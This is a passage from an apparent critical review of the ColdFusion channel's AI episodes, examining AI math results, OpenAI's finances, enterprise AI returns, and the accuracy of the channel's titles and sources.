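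Mathematics changed just as quickly. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* recounts how OpenAI published a counterexample in May 2026 to the unit distance conjecture, a geometric claim open since 1946. The following month, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten problems. Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that seven of the ten got a passing grade across four AI systems. In July AI settled the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial equations. Fortune's *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (2026) described the reaction.

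Many mathematicians were uneasy because the systems worked, while others objected to OpenAI's conduct. When the company released ten more results that summer, some experts accused it of research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. A company can publish a correct proof and still break the rules of scholarship, so the accusation is about OpenAI's behaviour rather than what its systems can do.

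*AI Keeps Pissing Off Mathematicians*, a 23-minute ColdFusion episode from later in 2026, could be about either grievance, and its title alone doesn't show which one Altraide took up. The title *The AI Industry is a Complete Mess* could likewise refer to products, finances or both.

### Does it pay?

AI can be profitable for the businesses that buy it even if the companies that sell it lose money by charging too little.

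Altraide's February episode on OpenAI examined the company's business. OpenAI had just announced plans to introduce adverts, which Altman had once called a last resort. ChatGPT's market share had fallen from about 86 to 65 per cent in a year, although a smaller share of a growing market can still mean more customers. Altraide's main concern was spending. According to the summary of the episode, OpenAI had committed more than $1 trillion to infrastructure over eight years, with recurring revenue of about $13 billion. Spread evenly, the commitments come to $125 billion a year, almost ten times that revenue. Altraide also cited internal forecasts of a $14 billion loss in 2026 and raised the possibility of bankruptcy by 2027.

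The revenue figure soon looked low. The Information's *OpenAI Generated Nearly $6 Billion in Revenue in First Quarter* credits part of the growth in early 2026 to Codex, OpenAI's coding product. At nearly $6 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take in about $24 billion a year, still only a fifth of its annual commitments if they are spread evenly.

Investors also kept funding OpenAI. By April it had raised $122 billion, according to Summify's *OpenAI Kills Sora then Descends into Chaos*, a machine summary of Altraide's next episode on the company. The new money makes an early bankruptcy less likely, but it doesn't make the business profitable. Altraide was right about the size of the gap, and he sensibly left open whether OpenAI would survive it.

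Sora shows that an impressive AI product can earn far less than it costs to run. The app climbed the download charts and attracted a reported billion-dollar deal with Disney. But Summify gives a reported running cost of up to $15 million a day and lifetime revenue of $2.1 million. At $15 million a day, that revenue would have covered less than three and a half hours. OpenAI closed the app and turned towards business software and robotics.

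Altraide's June 2026 episode on data centres offers weaker evidence. According to TheTVDB's description of *Why Building AI Data Centres Isn’t Working Anymore* (2026), half of AI data centre projects face delay or cancellation. A company may cancel a project because it no longer expects enough demand, but a delayed project may only be waiting for electricity or planning permission. Data centres can be in short supply even when demand for AI is very strong.

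The evidence on companies that buy AI has stayed closer to Altraide's view. In the "96% of Jobs" episode he cited a finding by the accounting firm PwC that many chief executives saw no immediate return on AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent. Models had improved enormously in the meantime, but this had not quickly brought profits to more companies. Businesses need time to reorganise their work around a new tool. Competition can also force them to pass their savings on to customers, so AI can be useful to them without raising their profits.

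The McKinsey figure measures how many companies report gains, not how large the gains are, so the 37 per cent may be gaining more than before. It is also less bleak than the best-known number from the sources for the replaced-staff episode, an MIT report's finding that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. In the MIT report, success depended mainly on a pilot's effect on company finances, so its figure is unrelated to the 96 per cent in Altraide's later title. The MIT and McKinsey findings are compatible, because a company that makes money from only one of its 20 pilots has a failure rate of 95 per cent but can still truthfully report that AI has raised its profits.

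## Sensationalism, accuracy and sources

### Praise and criticism

Published opinion of ColdFusion is mostly favourable and brief. In *The A.I.War*, a February post on the community site of the software company ForgeRock, Eric Kolotyluk (2023) responded to the episode "Google Panics Over ChatGPT [The AI Wars Have Begun]" and recommended the channel's videos as "high quality, relevant, and interesting". He accused much of the media of exploiting sensationalism about AI, but did not include ColdFusion. He thought the danger to Google was real because the company had called a "Code Red" meeting about Microsoft's alliance with OpenAI. He was judging the importance of the story and did not check the episode's facts.

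Listeners left ten reviews, all positive, on the page for the audio feed that Altraide published from 2019 to 2022. Three praised his voice. One reviewer called him an "expert-level journalist", and another's only complaint was that the episodes were too short. But people who review a podcast usually like it already, and all ten wrote before ChatGPT was released.

*For your consideration* (2024), a list of recommended videos on Old Dominion University's website, is more relevant to his coverage of AI. It includes the "96% of Jobs" episode and a Royal Institution lecture by the mathematician Hannah Fry. But most of the AI videos on the list are sceptical, so the compiler may have picked Altraide's as much for its conclusion as for its quality.

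Few people have criticised ColdFusion in detail under their real names. Some viewers have complained of sensationalism, but scattered complaints can't show what an audience of millions thinks. No critic seems to have published a thorough review of the AI episodes. That doesn't prove the episodes are accurate, since few publications review YouTube documentaries as they do films or books.

The closest Altraide has come to a reply was in 2017, long before most of the AI episodes. When Tubefilter asked him about contrasting opinions, he said that their range seemed to be growing and that the task was to tell constructive feedback from comments by "someone who is trying to be counterproductive". This is a sensible rule for a large comment section, but it leaves him to decide which critics are constructive.

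### Titles

Several episodes have appeared under more than one title. YouTube lets a channel change a title at any time, and other sites keep whichever title was current when someone copied it, so the listings generally don't show which came first.

| Subject | More dramatic title | Calmer title |
|---|---|---|
| AI and thinking | AI is Making You Dumber. Here's Why | Is AI Making Us Dumber? |
| Replaced staff | Replacing Humans with AI is Going Horribly Wrong | Why Companies Are Regretting Laying off Humans for AI |
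| Song generators | AI Just Ended Music (Now it's Personal) | Did AI Just End Human Made Music? |
| AI videos on YouTube | YouTube is Collapsing | YouTube is Already 20% AI Slop |
| The Post Office scandal | How Government Negligence Sent Thousands to Prison | The Post Office Scandal Explained |

The two titles about replaced staff almost certainly belong to one episode, because the description on TheTVDB matches the one that circulated under the other title, including the misprint "On the one had". digifella's *YouTube’s 20% AI Slop* (2026), a machine-generated summary, uses both of the YouTube episode's titles.

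The thinking episode's titles differ in substance. "AI is Making You Dumber" is a causal claim that includes the viewer. The survey behind the episode can't support that claim, so a question suits the evidence better, as does Altraide's milder description. His catalogue on Summify has the calmer titles for both this episode and the Post Office one.

One title for the episode about replaced staff, "Going Horribly Wrong", implies that every attempt to replace people with AI is going badly. "Companies Are Regretting" is narrower, though a viewer could still take it to mean most companies. Neither title includes the description's concession that AI has disrupted some roles.

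Calmer titles can also be unclear. "20% AI Slop" doesn't specify what the percentage is a share of. AI-made videos could make up different shares of uploads, viewing time and YouTube's recommendations to new users. The "96% of Jobs" title has a similar problem, since the study behind it counted freelance projects.

The title of the Post Office episode, which isn't about AI, is wrong about how many people went to prison. Faulty accounting software called Horizon made it look as though people running local post offices in Britain had stolen money. Courts convicted more than 900 of them, and roughly a quarter of those went to prison, which puts the number imprisoned in the hundreds. Thousands of people suffered in other ways, many by having to repay money they had never taken.

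The charge of sensationalism is fair for many of the titles but weaker for the episodes, which usually contain the qualifications that the titles lack. Many more people scroll past a title than play the video, so most of them miss those qualifications, even if a dramatic title draws some viewers to a more careful film. The dramatic style is a choice, since Altraide has also published milder titles, including "Are we all wrong about AI?"

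### Where the facts come from

The 20 sources that ColdFusion listed for the replaced-staff episode include no studies. Five of them cover just two stories, so the list provides less independent evidence than 20 separate reports would. A Gizmodo article and a Reddit thread cover the bank that replaced workers with a chatbot and then rehired them. Another Reddit thread, an article in *Fortune* and apparently one in the *Telegraph* cover the MIT report on failed AI pilots.

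Some of the other links have little to do with replacing staff. The *Telegraph* articles include ones about Meta's chatbots having "sensual" conversations with children, ChatGPT driving people mad, and a researcher who turned down a billion-dollar pay offer. They may have supplied background or a passing example. The list doesn't show which link goes with which statement in the episode, so a viewer who doubts a claim has to search all of them.

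News coverage can lose details of a study, as it did with the MIT report. Fortune reported in its headline that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The report is *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, a group that works on networks of AI agents. They reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences. Fortune instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees.

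For AI tools built for a specific business task, Challapally and colleagues reported how many organisations reached each stage:

60% considered such a tool → 20% ran a pilot → 5% put one into successful use

The 5 per cent is a share of all the organisations, including those that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was:

5 ÷ 20 = 25%

On these figures, three-quarters of the organisations that ran a pilot had not got a tool into successful use, which is still a poor result but well below 95 per cent. Fortune's headline had a basis in the report, where Challapally and colleagues also wrote that only 5 per cent of pilots were producing large returns. Their summary had already blurred the distinction between the two measures.

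The headline also left out the best-known tools, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. About 40 per cent of organisations had deployed them, and employees at more than 90 per cent of the companies surveyed used personal AI accounts for work. Those uses could save a worker time without showing up in the company's profits. Challapally and colleagues blamed many of the failures on tools that didn't learn from feedback or fit into existing routines. They recommended systems that could remember and adapt, a remedy in which their group has an interest.

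The study supports the modest conclusion that few of the organisations studied had made measurable gains from specialised AI tools in the first half of 2025. Recruiting at conferences doesn't produce a representative sample of companies, and the success rates are based largely on interviews rather than company accounts. The study also didn't measure whether employers regretted layoffs, the subject of Altraide's episode. The list shows that he had seen the 95 per cent claim, but it doesn't show how he worded it on screen.

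There is still a good case for using secondary sources in an explainer, because many business events have no study behind them. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, reversed 45 job cuts in August 2025 after its union disputed the claim that a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. A reporter can put the union's account to the bank, which a documentary maker on a three-day schedule probably can't do. Press coverage can also be more reliable than a primary source with something to sell, such as a company announcement. A social media post can be a primary source for one worker's experience, but it can't show that the experience is common.

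Secondary sources are a weaker choice when the claim is a statistic and the study is available. An explainer that relies on them can leave out the definition, sample and date, which a viewer needs to judge the number. Altraide did better with the "96% of Jobs" episode. His description, which *For your consideration* reproduces, links directly to the Remote Labor Index paper and the project's website, so a viewer could check the title against the study in a few minutes.

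Sourcing for the ChatGPT episode was poorer, at least in the surviving copy of its description. The description links to interviews with Sam Altman but has nothing under the heading "Sources:", though the site that copied it may have cut the list. Even an untidy list, like the one Altraide published for the replaced-staff episode, is much better than none, because it lets outsiders find the faults described here.

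### Accuracy

Altraide's published descriptions are the safest place to check his accuracy, because their wording is certain. In the description for the Builder.ai episode, he wrote that the company had fooled investors "out of billions of dollars". Builder.ai had raised roughly $450 million, so the description made the loss several times larger than it could have been. He may have confused the money investors put in with the company's valuation, which was more than $1 billion at its height.

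The detailed evidence about the ChatGPT episode comes from machine summaries, which can introduce errors. According to TwinMind's summary, the episode described ChatGPT as 100 times smaller than GPT-3 but better. Summify's summary covers the training method without mentioning size, so the mistake could be TwinMind's. But the claim is specific and closely resembles a real finding about a different model, so TwinMind may not have invented it.

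The size of a language model usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. GPT-3 has 175 billion. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, which they trained in three sizes: 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. People who compared the answers preferred those of the smallest InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, even though it was far smaller:

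175 billion ÷ 1.3 billion ≈ 135

This is probably where "100 times smaller" came from. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year, it called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said it was based on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, but did not publish its size. The InstructGPT paper therefore can't show that ChatGPT was 100 times smaller than GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT model was also the same size as GPT-3.

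The word "better" also needs qualifying. Ouyang and colleagues mainly measured which answers people preferred on the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, and human feedback made the models slightly worse on some standard language tests. The broader point that TwinMind attributes to the episode still holds, because human feedback did make a small model more useful than a much larger one. But the size claim fits badly with the episode's worry about cost. Other things being equal, a model with a hundredth of the parameters needs far less computing power for each answer, so a viewer who believed the claim should have expected ChatGPT to be much cheaper to run than GPT-3.

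The same summary contains another doubtful claim, that OpenAI was funding the largest basic income experiment in the world. The trial gave 1,000 Americans $1,000 a month for three years, which was unusually generous, and it was large by American standards. But the charity GiveDirectly had already begun a trial in Kenya that paid much smaller amounts to about 20,000 people, some of them for 12 years. The claim may have come from Altman, since his are the only interviews linked in the description.

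The roughly 100 malfunction reports in the "96% of Jobs" episode have a different weakness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects such reports from manufacturers, hospitals, doctors and patients, warns that they can be incomplete or unverified, and that a report does not by itself prove that the device caused the event. Manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. According to Summify's summary of the episode, some of the reports involved misidentified instruments and some were linked to harm.

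A report about an operation that used AI could therefore mean that the software misled the surgeon, that another part of the device failed, or that the surgeon made a mistake unrelated to either. To tell these apart, investigators would need the device's records and an account of what the surgeon saw and did.

The count could also be too low, because hospitals and doctors don't report every problem. The reports don't establish how many patients AI has injured, but a cluster of them is a good reason to investigate a device and supports the call for human oversight in Summify's summary of the episode.
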